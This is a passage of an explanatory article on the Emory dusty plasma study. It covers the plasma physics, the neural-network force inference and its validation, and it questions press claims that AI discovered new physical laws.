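# The Emory dusty plasma result: did AI discover new physical laws?

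## The claim and the physics behind it

A dusty plasma is an ionized gas that contains solid particles. The gas holds free electrons and positively charged ions. The particles collect both, and each ends up with enough electric charge to push its neighbours and to float in an electric field. Examples include Saturn's rings, comet tails and the noctilucent clouds that form high in the Earth's atmosphere. Unwanted dusty plasmas also form inside the machines that make computer chips.

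Physicists like to experiment on dusty plasmas because the particles are large and slow. A camera can follow every particle in a small dusty plasma, which it can't do for the atoms of a liquid, and the way the particles speed up, slow down and turn gives information about the forces on them. Turning that information into a theory has proved hard. Wang, Burton and colleagues (2026) write in *DustNET*, a review by about thirty specialists, that after decades of research the field still lacks a unified "standard model" that could predict what a dusty plasma will do across its full range of sizes and times.

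The experimental physicist Justin Burton and the theorist Ilya Nemenman, both at Emory University in Atlanta, worked on one piece of this problem with two graduate students, Wentao Yu and Eslam Abdelaleem. They levitated plastic spheres about 10 micrometres wide in a plasma and recorded their motion in three dimensions. They then trained a small neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes until the output fits the data) to work out the forces between the spheres. The network runs on a desktop computer.

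### What was claimed, and when

"We showed that we can use AI to discover new physics," Burton said in the July 2025 Emory News article *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma*. The university went further, counting the work among the few cases in which scientists had used AI "to discover new physical laws governing the natural world", rather than only to process data or make predictions. Nemenman said the team could describe the forces with more than 99% accuracy and that some common theoretical assumptions about them "are not quite accurate". The accuracy figure is based on how well the model reproduces measured accelerations. Nemenman also said that, despite all the talk of AI revolutionizing science, an AI system has only rarely been the direct source of "something fundamentally new".

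In April 2026, ScienceDaily, a website that republishes institutions' press material, ran the story with the message that AI can discover new laws of nature as well as analyze data and make predictions. Many readers first learned of the work there. The story reissued Emory's material from 2025 and reported no new experiment. The project was by then at least five years old.

*Extracting Dynamical laws in Dusty Plasmas using Machine Learning*, a conference abstract from March 2021, sets out the plan to track levitated particles in three dimensions and "tease apart the known and unknown forces". The team posted the first preprint of its paper on October 8, 2023. In a conference presentation that autumn, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, Yu, Burton and colleagues said they had found "a new scaling law" for the charge on a particle. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues posted a revised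 preprint, *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, in September 2024. Its abstract begins by suggesting that natural laws may be too complex for human intuition and that "how we discover laws must change".

In the third version, dated April 9, 2025, the physicists cut that opening and changed the title to *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues; paper first posted in 2023). The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper under that title on July 31, 2025, according to *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in the Fourth State of Matter* (Clark, 2026). Clark's piece is a reissue of the Emory release. SciTechDaily ran it on February 21, 2026, two months before ScienceDaily's version, with the claim that AI "can help uncover new laws of nature" in a picture caption.

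On March 10, 2026, the National Academy of Sciences (2026) announced that the editors of PNAS had given the paper a Cozzarelli Prize, one of six chosen from more than 3,600 research articles published in 2025. Emory News' *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026), published on May 12, repeated the sentence about new physical laws. The academy was more careful in its citation. It credited the model with measurements of particle charge that deviate from theory, and said the study suggests that machine learning "could help develop physical laws" for many-body systems (systems of many interacting parts).

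Emory was still using the strong wording when the US Department of Energy gave Burton and Nemenman a follow-on award on July 22, 2026. Its provost again spoke of "uncovering new physical laws", according to Emory News' *Emory receives U.S. Genesis Mission award to speed discovery through AI* (2026). In the same article, Nemenman described the ultimate goal as "an equivalent of the ideal gas law" for more complex systems, which implies that such a general law has not yet been found.

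The phrase "new laws of nature" comes mostly from the press material, while the final paper uses "unexpected physics". Both refer to the same two findings: a particle's charge does not grow with its size in the way the usual theory predicts, and the range of the force between two particles depends on how big they are. Understanding why either finding would surprise a plasma physicist requires knowing how the particles come to float and push on one another.

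### How a particle charges and floats

When a neutral plastic sphere enters a plasma, both electrons and ions strike it. The electrons are far lighter and, in Emory's chamber, far hotter. Yu and colleagues give 1–2 electronvolts (above 10,000 °C) for the electrons and 0.04 electronvolts for the ions and the gas. Electrons therefore hit the sphere much more often, and it becomes negatively charged. As the charge grows, the sphere repels more electrons and attracts more ions, until the two currents cancel and the charge stops growing. These spheres then hold roughly 10,000 surplus electrons.

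The balance, and therefore the charge, depends on the local density and temperature of the plasma, so a particle gains or loses charge as it moves. The standard simple account, orbital-motion-limited (OML) theory, treats the particle as a small spherical capacitor and predicts a charge proportional to its diameter.

The same imbalance charges the electrode below, which in Emory's apparatus is an aluminium disk 15 centimetres across. It sits in argon at about a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A few watts of radio-frequency power ionize the gas, and the electrode settles at 5 to 15 volts negative. The negative electrode repels electrons, leaving a thin layer above it, called the plasma sheath, in which positive ions outnumber electrons. The electric field in the sheath is strong and points down toward the electrode, so it pushes negative particles up.

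One of the larger spheres, 12.8 micrometres wide, has a mass of 1.65 nanograms and weighs about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. With 10,000 surplus electrons, it needs a field of about 10 volts per millimetre to hold it up. The field weakens with height, so the upward push on a particle grows if it sinks and shrinks if it rises. The particle hovers where the push equals its weight, about 4 millimetres above the metal, and heavier particles hover lower.

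Chipmakers learned about this levitation in the late 1980s. As Wang and colleagues recount, particles that had grown inside the processing plasma stayed suspended until someone switched it off, then settled on the silicon wafers and ruined the circuits. The effect is convenient for laboratory work, but it holds the particles in the sheath, the part of a plasma where the simple theories work worst. On Earth, the particles have to stay there unless an extra force, such as a laser trap, holds them elsewhere.

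### Ion wakes and unequal forces

The electric field that lifts the negatively charged particles also pulls positive ions down through the sheath at supersonic speed. Each particle bends the paths of passing ions so that they converge just below it, forming a region of extra positive charge called an ion wake. Theorists often model the wake as a single positive charge at a fixed distance below the particle.

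Two negatively charged particles, one a little higher than the other, repel each other directly with equal and opposite forces, as Newton's third law requires. Their wakes add unequal forces. The upper particle's wake extends down near the lower particle and attracts it. The lower particle's wake is further down, well away from the upper particle, and attracts the upper particle only weakly.

An example with made-up but reasonable numbers shows how much this can matter. Two particles are 0.5 millimetres apart horizontally and 0.3 vertically. Each has a wake 0.3 millimetres below it that carries 70% as much charge as the particle, with the opposite sign. The example ignores everything else in the plasma. The upper particle's wake is level with the lower particle, and its sideways pull on the lower particle is 111% of the upper particle's direct sideways push, so the lower particle moves toward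 the upper one. The lower particle's wake pulls the upper particle sideways with only 29% of the force of the direct push, so the upper particle moves away. If the two particles are level, each is equally far from the other's wake and the forces match again.

Physicists call such a force non-reciprocal. Emory's team explains it with two boats crossing a lake. Each boat makes waves that push on the other, and their effect depends on whether the boats travel side by side or one behind the other. The leading boat disturbs the water that the trailing boat crosses, but the trailing boat has no such effect on the leader. In the plasma, the particles hover while ions stream past them, but the geometry is the same, with the upper particle leading and the lower one trailing. "A leading particle attracts the trailing particle," Nemenman told Emory News, "but the trailing particle always repels the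 leading one."

None of this violates conservation of momentum. When a particle deflects an ion, the ion pushes back on the particle with equal force. The same holds for every other interaction in the chamber, so the total momentum of the particles, ions, electrons, gas and electrode is conserved. The mismatch appears only when one leaves out the plasma and describes an effective "force of particle 2 on particle 1", which combines the particle's own push with the pull of its wake. The two particles can then gain momentum as a pair because the ions carry off the opposite amount. They can also gain energy, which ultimately comes from the power supply that keeps the ions flowing.

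Yu and colleagues used the network to infer the forces between two nearly identical particles. When one was 0.15 millimetres higher than the other, the push on the upper particle was about twice the push on the lower one at the closest separation, and the difference was clear at horizontal distances below 0.6 millimetres. With a height difference of 0.30 millimetres, the lower particle was attracted to the upper one. When the particles were at the same height, the two forces matched.

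Theory predicts this pattern, and the team presents its result as a confirmation. In his doctoral thesis, *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning* (2024), Yu notes that others had already observed non-reciprocal forces in experiments and modelled them in simulations, but that the field lacked an accurate measurement of their size. Press accounts that put these forces at the centre of the discovery can easily suggest that Emory discovered them.

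### The screened Coulomb force

For two particles at the same height, physicists have a standard formula. In empty space the repulsion between two charges falls with the square of the distance (Coulomb's law). In a plasma it falls faster, because a negative particle repels the electrons around it and gathers ions, and this cloud of net positive charge partly hides the particle from anything far away. The force at a horizontal distance ρ is

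F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) exp(−ρ/λ), with A = q₁q₂/4πε₀.

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two charges, ε₀ is the electric constant, and λ is the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the force. If λ is very large, the formula reduces to Coulomb's law, A/ρ².

Yu sets out where it comes from. Assume that the undisturbed plasma has equal densities n₀ of electrons and ions, and that both rearrange themselves around a particle as a gas in thermal equilibrium would. Assume next that the particle's electric potential U is weak, so that an electron or ion near it has much less electrical energy than thermal energy. The surplus charge at each point is then simply proportional to U, and the equation for the potential becomes ∇²U = U/λ². Its solution is Coulomb's potential multiplied by exp(−ρ/λ), and the slope of that solution gives the force. The derivation also fixes the screening length:

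1/λ² = (e²n₀/ε₀)(1/kTₑ + 1/kTᵢ),

where e is the charge of an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Tₑ and Tᵢ are the temperatures of electrons and ions. Nothing in this expression refers to the dust. Two big particles and two small ones in the same plasma should have the same λ, and that is why a λ that varies with particle size counts as a surprise.

Two particles with 10,000 surplus electrons each, placed 1 millimetre apart in a vacuum, would repel each other with a force of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons. With λ = 0.42 millimetres, a value that Yu and colleagues obtained for one pair, the force drops to 31% of that. With λ = 0.48 millimetres, their value for another pair, it drops to 38%, so a modest increase in λ raises the force by almost a quarter. At half the distance, the two forces are 67% and 72% of the vacuum force at that distance, so the force depends more on λ when the particles are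 further apart. These forces are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the weight of the 12.8-micrometre sphere, and the experimenters had to separate their effect on the particles' motion from that of other forces acting at the same time.

Yu acknowledges the formula's weaknesses. For a typical particle at 0.5 millimetres, the electrical energy is about equal to the thermal energy of the ions, although the derivation assumes it is small. Ions in the sheath also move too fast to form a screening cloud, so the electrons should do the screening, which would make λ 1–2 millimetres. The formula also leaves out the wake. A stays the same when the two particles are exchanged, so the forces on them are always reciprocal, whatever their heights, charges or screening length.

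The real force between two particles in a sheath therefore depends on the distance between them, their heights and the particles themselves, and nobody has a formula for it.

### Three uses of machine learning

Emory's claim about AI concerns that gap. Physicists use machine learning for several jobs, and the claim is about only one of them.

The most familiar is predicting what a system will do next. Yu gives the example of a model that compresses video of a campfire into a few numbers, fits an equation for how those numbers change, and produces the next frames. One can test such a model by comparing its predictions with what happens. But a model can predict well without getting the physics right. Yu compares this to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, circles upon circles that forecast the positions of the planets very well even though they put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

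Machine learning can also estimate the coefficients of an equation whose form is already known. Yu did this in an earlier part of the thesis, for one or two particles moving slightly around their equilibrium positions. The form of the equations is known for such small motions, and machine learning estimated the coefficients over 50% more accurately than conventional methods such as Fourier analysis.

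The Emory team claims something harder, which is to infer a function whose form nobody knew beforehand. Yu and colleagues write that their approach can learn "new, unanticipated interaction laws" from real experiments. They did not leave the network free to find anything whatever. They told it that each particle's acceleration is the sum of a drag, a force from the surroundings and a push or pull from every other particle, and they chose which quantities each of these could depend on. Within those limits the shape of the force was open. It could be attractive or repulsive, and it did not have to be the same in both directions. (Searching a long list of candidate terms for a short equation is a neighbouring approach, with the difference that the right terms have to be on the list.)

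The work combines all three. The team trained the network by comparing its output with measured accelerations, which is a test of prediction, but they wanted it to find the unknown force function. They then fitted that function with the screened Coulomb formula to get a charge and a screening length for each particle, which is ordinary parameter estimation. The two findings that Emory advertises as new physics came from this last step, so they depend on an old formula as well as on the network. Yu and colleagues warn that the formula's charge and screening length need to be interpreted with care.

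An inferred force is harder to check than a forecast. A forecast can be compared with what later happens, but no instrument in the chamber directly measured the force between two particles. The physicists had only the recorded motion, which they used both to infer the forces and to test whether they had inferred them correctly.

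## Recording the motion and building the network

A particle's motion gives information about the forces only where the particle has been. If two spheres are at rest half a millimetre apart, we can infer that all the forces on each one cancel at that separation, but not how hard the spheres would push on each other at twice the distance. The Emory physicists had run into this limit in an earlier project, and they got around it in the later experiment by keeping the particles moving.

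### The 2022 method

In *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas*, Yu, Cho and Burton (2022) studied one or two spheres that jittered around their resting positions. Over such small distances the forces act like springs, and only the coefficients of the equation of motion are unknown. A single particle has six coefficients, including the drag, the average stiffness of the electrical trap that holds it, and the difference in stiffness between the trap's two horizontal axes.

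The team simulated 400,000 trajectories with random coefficients and reduced each one to 132 statistics, such as the peak of its frequency spectrum. They trained a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees to infer the coefficients from the statistics, then applied both to real recordings. The simulations included the faults of real data, such as slow drift and errors from the camera's pixels. Underdamped Langevin inference, an established statistical method, did about as well as the trained models on clean simulated data, but its errors were two to three times larger than the models' errors when the faults were included.

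To check the models on real particles, the physicists pulled a sphere aside with a small magnet outside the chamber, removed the magnet in a fraction of a second and filmed the sphere as it swung back. They used this motion to calculate independent values for four of the six coefficients, and the models' estimates agreed with them within the expected error.

This was still a long way from a force law. For two particles, the method measures how strongly they repel each other at their resting separation r₀ and how steeply the repulsion falls with distance there. It expresses these as two frequencies, ω₋ and ωₚ. To turn the frequencies into a screening length, one has to assume the screened Coulomb formula, which gives

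λ = (r₀/2) [(ωₚ² + ω₋²)/√(ωₚ⁴ − ω₋⁴) − 1].

When screening is weak, the two frequencies are almost equal and the denominator is close to zero, so a small error in either frequency causes a large error in λ. The errors in charge and screening length could be ten times as large as the errors in the frequencies.

Yu lists further limits in the thesis. The method gives the force at only one height, although a particle's charge changes with height. It treats the two particles as nearly identical, so it can't show how the force depends on size. It also relies on simulated training data, and simulating a system requires first choosing an equation for it. The 2022 paper closed by suggesting that it might be possible to infer the forces between particles from experimental data alone when many particles move vigorously, because those forces then outweigh the random kicks from the gas.

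### Keeping the particles in motion

The later experiment had five runs, with 9, 10, 13, 15 and 18 spheres of melamine-formaldehyde, a hard plastic, in argon at 0.75 to 1.20 pascals. The team deliberately mixed three sizes, with labelled diameters of 8.00, 9.46 and 12.8 micrometres, so the largest spheres have about four times the mass of the smallest. Spheres with the same label also differ a little. The manufacturer's tolerance for the largest size is 0.32 micrometres, or about 7% in mass.

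Drag from the gas would take away most of the particles' speed in a second or two, and they would settle into fixed positions. To keep them moving, the physicists put a neodymium magnet 7.5 centimetres wide inside the electrode, producing a field of about 0.04 tesla at the particles. Ions moving down to the electrode also have some sideways velocity, so the magnetic field bends their paths into a swirl, and they drag the particles around with them.

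*3D tracking of particles in a dusty plasma by laser sheet tomography* (Yu and Burton, 2023) describes an early run of this kind with 15 particles. Each circuit took about half a second. The particles ranged over about 3 millimetres horizontally but only 0.2 millimetres vertically, and the lighter ones, which hovered higher, ranged more widely than the heavier ones. Because the particles don't circulate in step, the distance between any two keeps changing, so a recording of less than a minute covers a wide range of separations.

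Yu and colleagues found that they needed about nine particles for the motion to stay irregular. Smaller groups tended to form a crystal that rotated as a whole, with every particle keeping the same neighbours at the same distances. Nine particles could also form a crystal. The team filmed one group that did, and used another, more active group of nine in the analysis.

Irregular motion also helps to separate one force from another. If a particle went around the same loop at the same speed every time, its velocity would be a fixed function of its position, and no analysis could distinguish drag, which depends on velocity, from a trapping force that depends on position. Separating the forces therefore requires particles to pass through the same place at different speeds and with their neighbours in different arrangements.

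### Tracking in three dimensions

Burton's laboratory had earlier lit its particles with a fixed horizontal sheet of laser light and filmed them from above. A particle that rose or sank out of the sheet disappeared from the film. Fast particles were also harder to follow, and Yu points out that this made the average energy the laboratory calculated from the tracked particles too low. Setups with several cameras can record motion in three dimensions, but in dense dust they typically followed individual particles for only 30 to 50 frames.

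Yu and Burton kept the single camera and moved the sheet. A small motor tilts a mirror back and forth so that the sheet sweeps through the particles at a steady rate, jumps back and starts again. A particle lights up only while the sheet, a few tenths of a millimetre thick, is passing through it. Its place in the image gives its horizontal position, and the frames in which it appears give its height. In the early run with the magnet, the sheet made 200 sweeps a second while the camera took 4,000 frames a second. Each sweep therefore produced 20 images and one three-dimensional position for each particle every 5 milliseconds, the same interval as in the later force experiments. A particle circling twice a second at a radius of 3 millimetres moves about 0.2 millimetres in that time, which is usually much less than the distance to its nearest neighbour.

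The physicists found the height of the sheet at each moment by standing a right-angled triangle of stiff paper in its path. The sheet made a bright line across the triangle, and because the triangle narrows toward the top, the length of the line gave the height. A paper rectangle 4 millimetres behind the triangle served as a ruler, since the line across it always had the same true length.

The raw positions needed three corrections. First, the sheet fans out from a mirror half a metre away, so it is slightly higher at the far side of the particles than at the near side. Second, the camera is also about half a metre away, so a particle near the edge of the image appears to move sideways when it only rises. For a particle 5 millimetres from the centre that bobs by 0.2 millimetres, this false shift is about 2 micrometres, and it repeats at the frequency of the bobbing. In one run, with horizontal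 motion at 0.6 hertz and vertical motion at 3.9 hertz, Yu and Burton found false peaks in the horizontal spectrum at 3.3 and 4.5 hertz, the difference and the sum of the two frequencies. A simple geometric correction removed these peaks. Third, the sheet reaches high and low particles at different moments of the sweep, so the software interpolates all positions to a common time.

One camera pixel covers far more than the width of a sphere. In the 2022 setup, a pixel was 51 micrometres across and successive slices were 200 micrometres apart, yet Yu and colleagues estimated that they could locate a particle to about 4 micrometres horizontally and 16 vertically. The light from one sphere spreads over roughly two pixels, and the open-source tracking program Trackpy finds the centre of the spot by weighting each pixel by its brightness. If one pixel receives three quarters of the light and its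 neighbour one quarter, the centre lies a quarter of the way from the middle of the first pixel to the middle of the second. The program calculates the height in the same way from the slices.

The calculated centres of small spots cluster near whole pixels. A particle that wanders freely should land on every fraction of a pixel about equally often, so a standard correction spreads the positions out to match. Blurring the image would also have helped, but the exposures were so short that the physicists needed every spot to be sharp and bright. They tested the precision by filming computer-generated dots moving along known paths on a projection screen.

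### Giving each particle an identity

If the spheres differ, the network needs a label for each one as well as accurate positions. A light particle and a heavy one in the same place accelerate differently, and a model that treated them as interchangeable would return an average force that might fit neither. The ideal label would be the particle's mass, but nobody can weigh the individual spheres as they float.

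Yu and colleagues labelled each particle with its mean height over the whole run. Heavier particles hover lower, so mean height ranks the spheres by size. In the 15-particle run, two small spheres had mean heights of 0.234 and 0.232 millimetres relative to the chosen zero level, and two large ones averaged −0.150 and −0.161 millimetres. The label only has to differ between particles that behave differently, and it doesn't have to be proportional to mass or any other property, because the network can learn how the label relates to behaviour.

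The network receives a particle's height at each moment separately from its mean height. A particle's charge depends on both its size and its position. Large particles are lower on average than small ones, so size and height are correlated. The model can separate their effects only because the particles bob up and down, which sometimes brings a large particle to a height that a small one also reaches. The bobbing was modest, with standard deviations between 0.033 and 0.12 millimetres in the five runs.

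This scheme depends on never mixing up two particles. Trackpy finds the spots in each frame and then links them into paths. It can swap two particles that come within about two volume elements of each other, which leaves both paths with the wrong label. Yu and Burton followed all 15 particles through more than 10,000 consecutive positions without a mix-up, but Yu and colleagues regard identifying particles as a bigger obstacle than computing time to studying large groups.

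### The equation of motion

The physicists did not ask the network to discover Newton's second law. They wrote it down and used it as the frame for everything else. For particle i,

aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼnᵢⱼ + eᵢ − γᵢvᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the particle's horizontal acceleration and vᵢ its horizontal velocity. The sum runs over every other particle j, which pushes or pulls on i with strength fᵢⱼ along nᵢⱼ, the horizontal direction from j to i. A positive fᵢⱼ therefore means repulsion. The environment contributes eᵢ, and γᵢ sets the strength of the drag. All these terms are reduced forces, meaning forces divided by the particle's mass, because we can infer only that ratio from the acceleration.

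As a rough example, a particle that goes around a circle of radius 3 millimetres every half-second accelerates toward the centre at about 0.47 metres per second squared. For one of the largest spheres, in argon at 1 pascal, drag contributes about 0.04. Two such spheres half a millimetre apart, with 10,000 surplus electrons each, also accelerate each other by about 0.04, though lighter or more highly charged spheres accelerate more. Most of the acceleration in this example comes from the environment. The pair force, which the team most wanted to learn, is a small part of the total except when particles come close.

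The equation leaves out vertical motion, where the imbalance is much worse. Gravity and the vertical electric force are about a hundred times larger than the other forces, so a small error in either would mask the force from a neighbouring particle. Vertical motion is also fast. At 25 hertz, the top of the range that Yu and Burton reported, recording 200 positions a second gives only eight points per oscillation. Yu and colleagues therefore inferred only horizontal forces, but let those forces depend on height.

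### The three networks

Three small neural networks supply the unknown functions in the equation, one each for the pair force, the environment and the drag. Each layer in such a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights. With enough of these sums, a network can approximate any smooth function, so the physicists did not have to guess a formula.

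| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Output | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair force | Horizontal distance, both current heights, both mean heights | 3 layers of 32 units | Reduced force times distance | 2,337 |
| Environment | x, y, current height, mean height | 3 layers of 16 units | Two horizontal force components | 658 |
| Drag | Mean height | 2 layers of 16 units | Drag coefficient | 321 |

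#### The pair force

The team runs the pair network separately for every pair and adds up the results. The sum imposes the assumption that forces are pairwise: the push of particle 2 on particle 1 stays the same whether or not particle 3 is nearby. Yu and colleagues expect this to hold to a first approximation in a dusty plasma. (Other systems can violate it.)

The only horizontal input is the distance between the two particles. This builds in the assumption that a pair interacts the same way at the centre of the group as near the edge, and in the same way whatever the horizontal direction of the line between them. The two particles' heights are separate inputs, so the force can depend on which particle is higher and on how deep in the sheath the pair is.

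Another assumption is that the horizontal force acts along the line between the particles. This follows if each ion wake lies straight below its particle. In this experiment the ions also swirl, so a wake could in principle trail a little to one side. The network could not represent the resulting sideways push.

Each pair goes through the network twice, once for the force on each particle, with the heights and labels exchanged. The two results don't have to match, so the model can represent non-reciprocal forces. But if both particles have the same label and height, exchanging them changes none of the inputs and the forces must match. The two nearly identical spheres whose forces matched at equal height were very close to this case, so their agreement is mostly built into the model. Particles of different sizes provide a real test of whether forces match at equal height.

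The network outputs the force multiplied by the distance, and the program then divides by the distance. An unscreened Coulomb force grows sixteenfold as the distance shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3 millimetres, while the product grows only fourfold and is therefore easier to fit. This method also avoids taking a square root for every pair.

#### The environment

The environment network takes a particle's position and label and gives two force components. It has to account for the electric field that keeps the particles from drifting off sideways and for the push of the swirling ions. Because the two components are separate outputs, the force doesn't have to be the slope of some energy landscape. This freedom is necessary here, since a swirling force keeps adding energy to a particle that goes around with it. (Emory News gives gravity as an example of an environmental force, but gravity acts vertically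 and has no place in the horizontal equation.)

#### The drag

The physicists fixed more of the drag than of the other two terms. They required it to be proportional to velocity and to point straight against it, and they let the network decide only how its strength depends on the particle's label. The linear form comes from Epstein's law, which applies when gas atoms travel much further between collisions than the width of the particle. At 1 pascal they travel about 5 millimetres, several hundred times the diameter of a sphere. For these spheres in argon, the law gives

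γ = 12.2 P/d,

with the pressure P in pascals, the diameter d in micrometres and γ in units of 1/second. At 1 pascal that comes to 0.95 for the largest spheres and about 1.5 for the smallest. The team didn't give the network this formula, which left it free for use as a check on the results.

#### What the networks share

All three networks use only the present state of the particles, so the model leaves out the short delay before a particle's charge adjusts to a new height. At lower pressures, this delay can make particles oscillate by themselves. The model also treats the plasma as steady throughout a run and omits random kicks from the gas, which dominated the motion in the 2022 experiments but are secondary here.

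Within these limits, the pair force can vary with distance, height and size in any smooth way. The team did not build in the screened Coulomb formula, a model of the wake or any theory of how particles charge.

### Why the inputs must differ

The experiment measures only the total acceleration. If the networks had the same inputs, the total could be divided among them in endless ways. For example, if the pair network received each particle's position in the chamber, it could account for part of the trapping force, the environment network could make up the difference, and the fit would be just as good. Yu and colleagues therefore kept the overlap between inputs small. The environment network receives the horizontal position, x and y, directly, while the pair network receives only the distance between particles. Velocity appears only in the drag term.

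Some ambiguity remains in how the total force is divided. If every pair force gained an extra repulsion that grows in proportion to distance, with strength k, the additions to particle i in a group of N would sum to kN times its displacement from the group's average position. When that average position hardly moves, this sum is almost the same as an outward force from the chamber, and a slightly stronger trap would cancel it. Training should limit the problem because it penalizes large weights, which discourages large forces that only cancel each other. Movement of the group's average position should also help, because the added forces then no longer cancel. Even so, a good fit to the total acceleration doesn't prove that each part is right.

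### Comparing accelerations without calculating them

To train the networks, the computer has to compare the forces they produce with the measured accelerations. But the camera records positions, and accelerations are hard to calculate from noisy positions. The obvious method takes three successive positions and calculates (x₊ − 2x₀ + x₋)/Δt². If each position has an independent error of 5 micrometres, the typical error in the numerator is √6 times as large, about 12 micrometres. Dividing by the square of 5 milliseconds gives an error of about 0.5 metres per second squared, which is as large as the whole acceleration in the example above and more than ten times the push between the two spheres.

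Yu and colleagues avoided this with the weak form of the equation of motion. Instead of asking whether the two sides of the equation agree at each instant, one asks whether their weighted averages agree over a short window of time. The weight w(t) is a smooth hump that falls to zero at both ends of the window and is flat there. Integrating by parts twice then gives

∫ w x″ dt = ∫ w″ x dt,

where each pair of primes stands for a second derivative with respect to time. The left side contains the acceleration, which nobody has measured well. The right side contains only the measured position and the second derivative of w, which is known exactly because the physicists chose w themselves.

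A simple case shows that this works. Take a window from t = −1 to t = 1 and the weight w = (1 − t²)², which is the shape the team used. Let the particle have a constant acceleration a, so that x = at²/2. On the left, the integral of w is 16/15, and the result is 16a/15. On the right, w″ = 12t² − 4, and the integral is

(a/2) ∫ (12t⁴ − 4t²) dt = (a/2)(24/5 − 8/3) = 16a/15.

The two sides agree, and calculating the right side did not require differentiating the particle's path. If the particle also has a starting position and a constant velocity, they add nothing to the right side, as they should. The drag term is handled similarly, with one integration by parts instead of two: ∫ w v dt = −∫ w′ x dt.

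The experiment uses a window of 16 time steps, or 80 milliseconds. With the team's weights and the same 5-micrometre errors, the error in the averaged acceleration is about 0.005 metres per second squared, roughly ninety times smaller than with three-point differencing. Most of the improvement comes from the longer time span, because a particle's path curves much more visibly in 80 milliseconds than in 10.

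A longer window also smooths out fast changes. A short calculation shows that this one keeps about 98% of an acceleration that oscillates twice a second, like the particles' circulation, but only about 3% of one that oscillates 25 times a second, like their fastest bobbing. It therefore preserves the horizontal motion but would remove much of the vertical. The smoothing doesn't bias the comparison, because the program averages the networks' forces with the same weights. In 80 milliseconds a particle can travel 3 millimetres and pass several neighbours, so the program calculates the forces from the particles' actual positions at every time step in the window before averaging them.

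The team also trained the network with a Huber loss, so that a tracking mistake on one particle couldn't dominate the fit. The penalty grows with the square of the mismatch between force and acceleration when the mismatch is small, as in ordinary least squares, but only linearly once the mismatch exceeds a quarter of the typical acceleration.

### The amount of data and the cost of training

The three networks have 3,316 adjustable numbers in total, calculated from the published layer sizes. That is tiny by the standards of modern AI and fewer than in the group's earlier work. The group's 2022 network for a single particle had five hidden layers and 132 inputs, which gives about 32,000 adjustable numbers if it produced all six coefficients at once. The team could train that network only because simulations supplied as many examples as they wanted.

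The new networks had to learn from the recordings alone. The 15-particle run lasted 49.4 seconds. With 200 positions a second and two horizontal directions for each particle, the run gives roughly 300,000 acceleration values, or about ninety for each adjustable number. That ratio overstates the amount of independent data, because neighbouring values come from overlapping windows and are strongly correlated. Counting only windows that don't overlap leaves about 18,500 values, or between five and six for each adjustable number. This is still a reasonable amount of data for smooth functions with so few inputs, particularly as each frame contains 105 pairs of particles.

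So little data is enough partly because of the model's structure. One pair network is used for all 105 pairs, so every encounter between any two particles helps train the same function. A network that took all 15 particles' positions at once would have to learn separately that particle 3 repels particle 8 and that particle 5 repels particle 11. It would also have to be rebuilt for a run with 18 particles. The drawback of the shared network is that every encounter has to fit the assumptions about pairs and symmetry.

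Training takes two to three hours on a desktop computer with an Intel 14900 processor. The time grows with the square of the number of particles because the program calculates the force for every pair. Ignoring distant pairs would make the time grow only in proportion to the number of particles, but the model would lose some accuracy. For each run, the physicists trained ten copies of the model, each with a different tenth of the recording kept back for testing. The R² scores come from these tests and measure how well the model reproduces accelerations it wasn't trained on. The physicists posted the code and all five sets of trajectories on GitHub, so anyone with a similar computer can repeat the analysis.

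Designing the model took far longer than training it. Burton, Nemenman, Yu and Abdelaleem met every week, and Nemenman told Emory News that they needed "more than a year of back-and-forth discussions" to settle on the structure. Burton said the difficulty was making the network obey the necessary rules while leaving it free to find physics that nobody had put in. Nemenman said the final structure "turned out to be fairly simple".

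## Checking that the inferred forces are right

The trained networks produce a force for any two spheres at any distance and height, whether or not that force is correct. Because the true force isn't known, Yu proposes in the thesis to infer the same quantity in two independent ways and check whether the results agree. The team did this with the mass of each sphere. They also tested the model on stretches of motion it hadn't trained on, and tried the method on a simulated plasma whose forces they had chosen.

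### Scores on held-back motion

Yu and colleagues tested each of the ten copies of the model on the tenth of the recording it hadn't trained on, a procedure called ten-fold cross-validation. Each tenth was an unbroken segment. In the 15-particle run, a segment lasted 4.94 seconds, long enough for a sphere to complete about ten circuits.

Testing on random frames would have been much easier for the model. The positions are only 5 milliseconds apart and the model averages over 80 milliseconds, so almost every test window would have overlapped with windows used in training. With whole segments, only about 3% of the test windows overlap with training windows, all of them near the ends of segments. Whole segments also help to reveal drift. If the plasma had changed much during a run, a model trained on the rest of the run would have done badly on some segments.

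The model doesn't forecast anything in this test. It receives the measured positions of all the spheres throughout the segment and has to give their accelerations. The score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared measured accelerations),

and the square root of 1 − R² is the typical error as a share of the typical acceleration.

| Particles | Pressure (pascals) | R² | Typical error |
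|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.9949 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.9921 | 8.9% |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.9912 | 9.4% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.9919 | 9.0% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 0.9963 | 6.1% |

These are good scores for a real experiment, and they don't depend much on the details of the networks. Yu found that changing settings such as the type of nonlinear function altered R² by only about 0.001. One of the functions got in through a typing error, and Yu kept it after finding it worked as well as the intended one.

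However, the test segments come from the same run as the training segments, with the same spheres in the same plasma. A high score shows that the model works for those spheres at other moments of the recording, but not that it would give the right forces for a sphere of a new size. The run has fifteen spheres, so the label that identifies them takes only fifteen values, and the test uses the same fifteen.

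The error bars on the inferred forces, masses and charges come from the spread among the ten copies of the model. Any two copies share eight of their nine training segments, and all ten have the same structure, so they can agree closely and still be wrong in the same way. Yu and colleagues note that their error bars do not include this kind of bias.

### What the 99% figure measures

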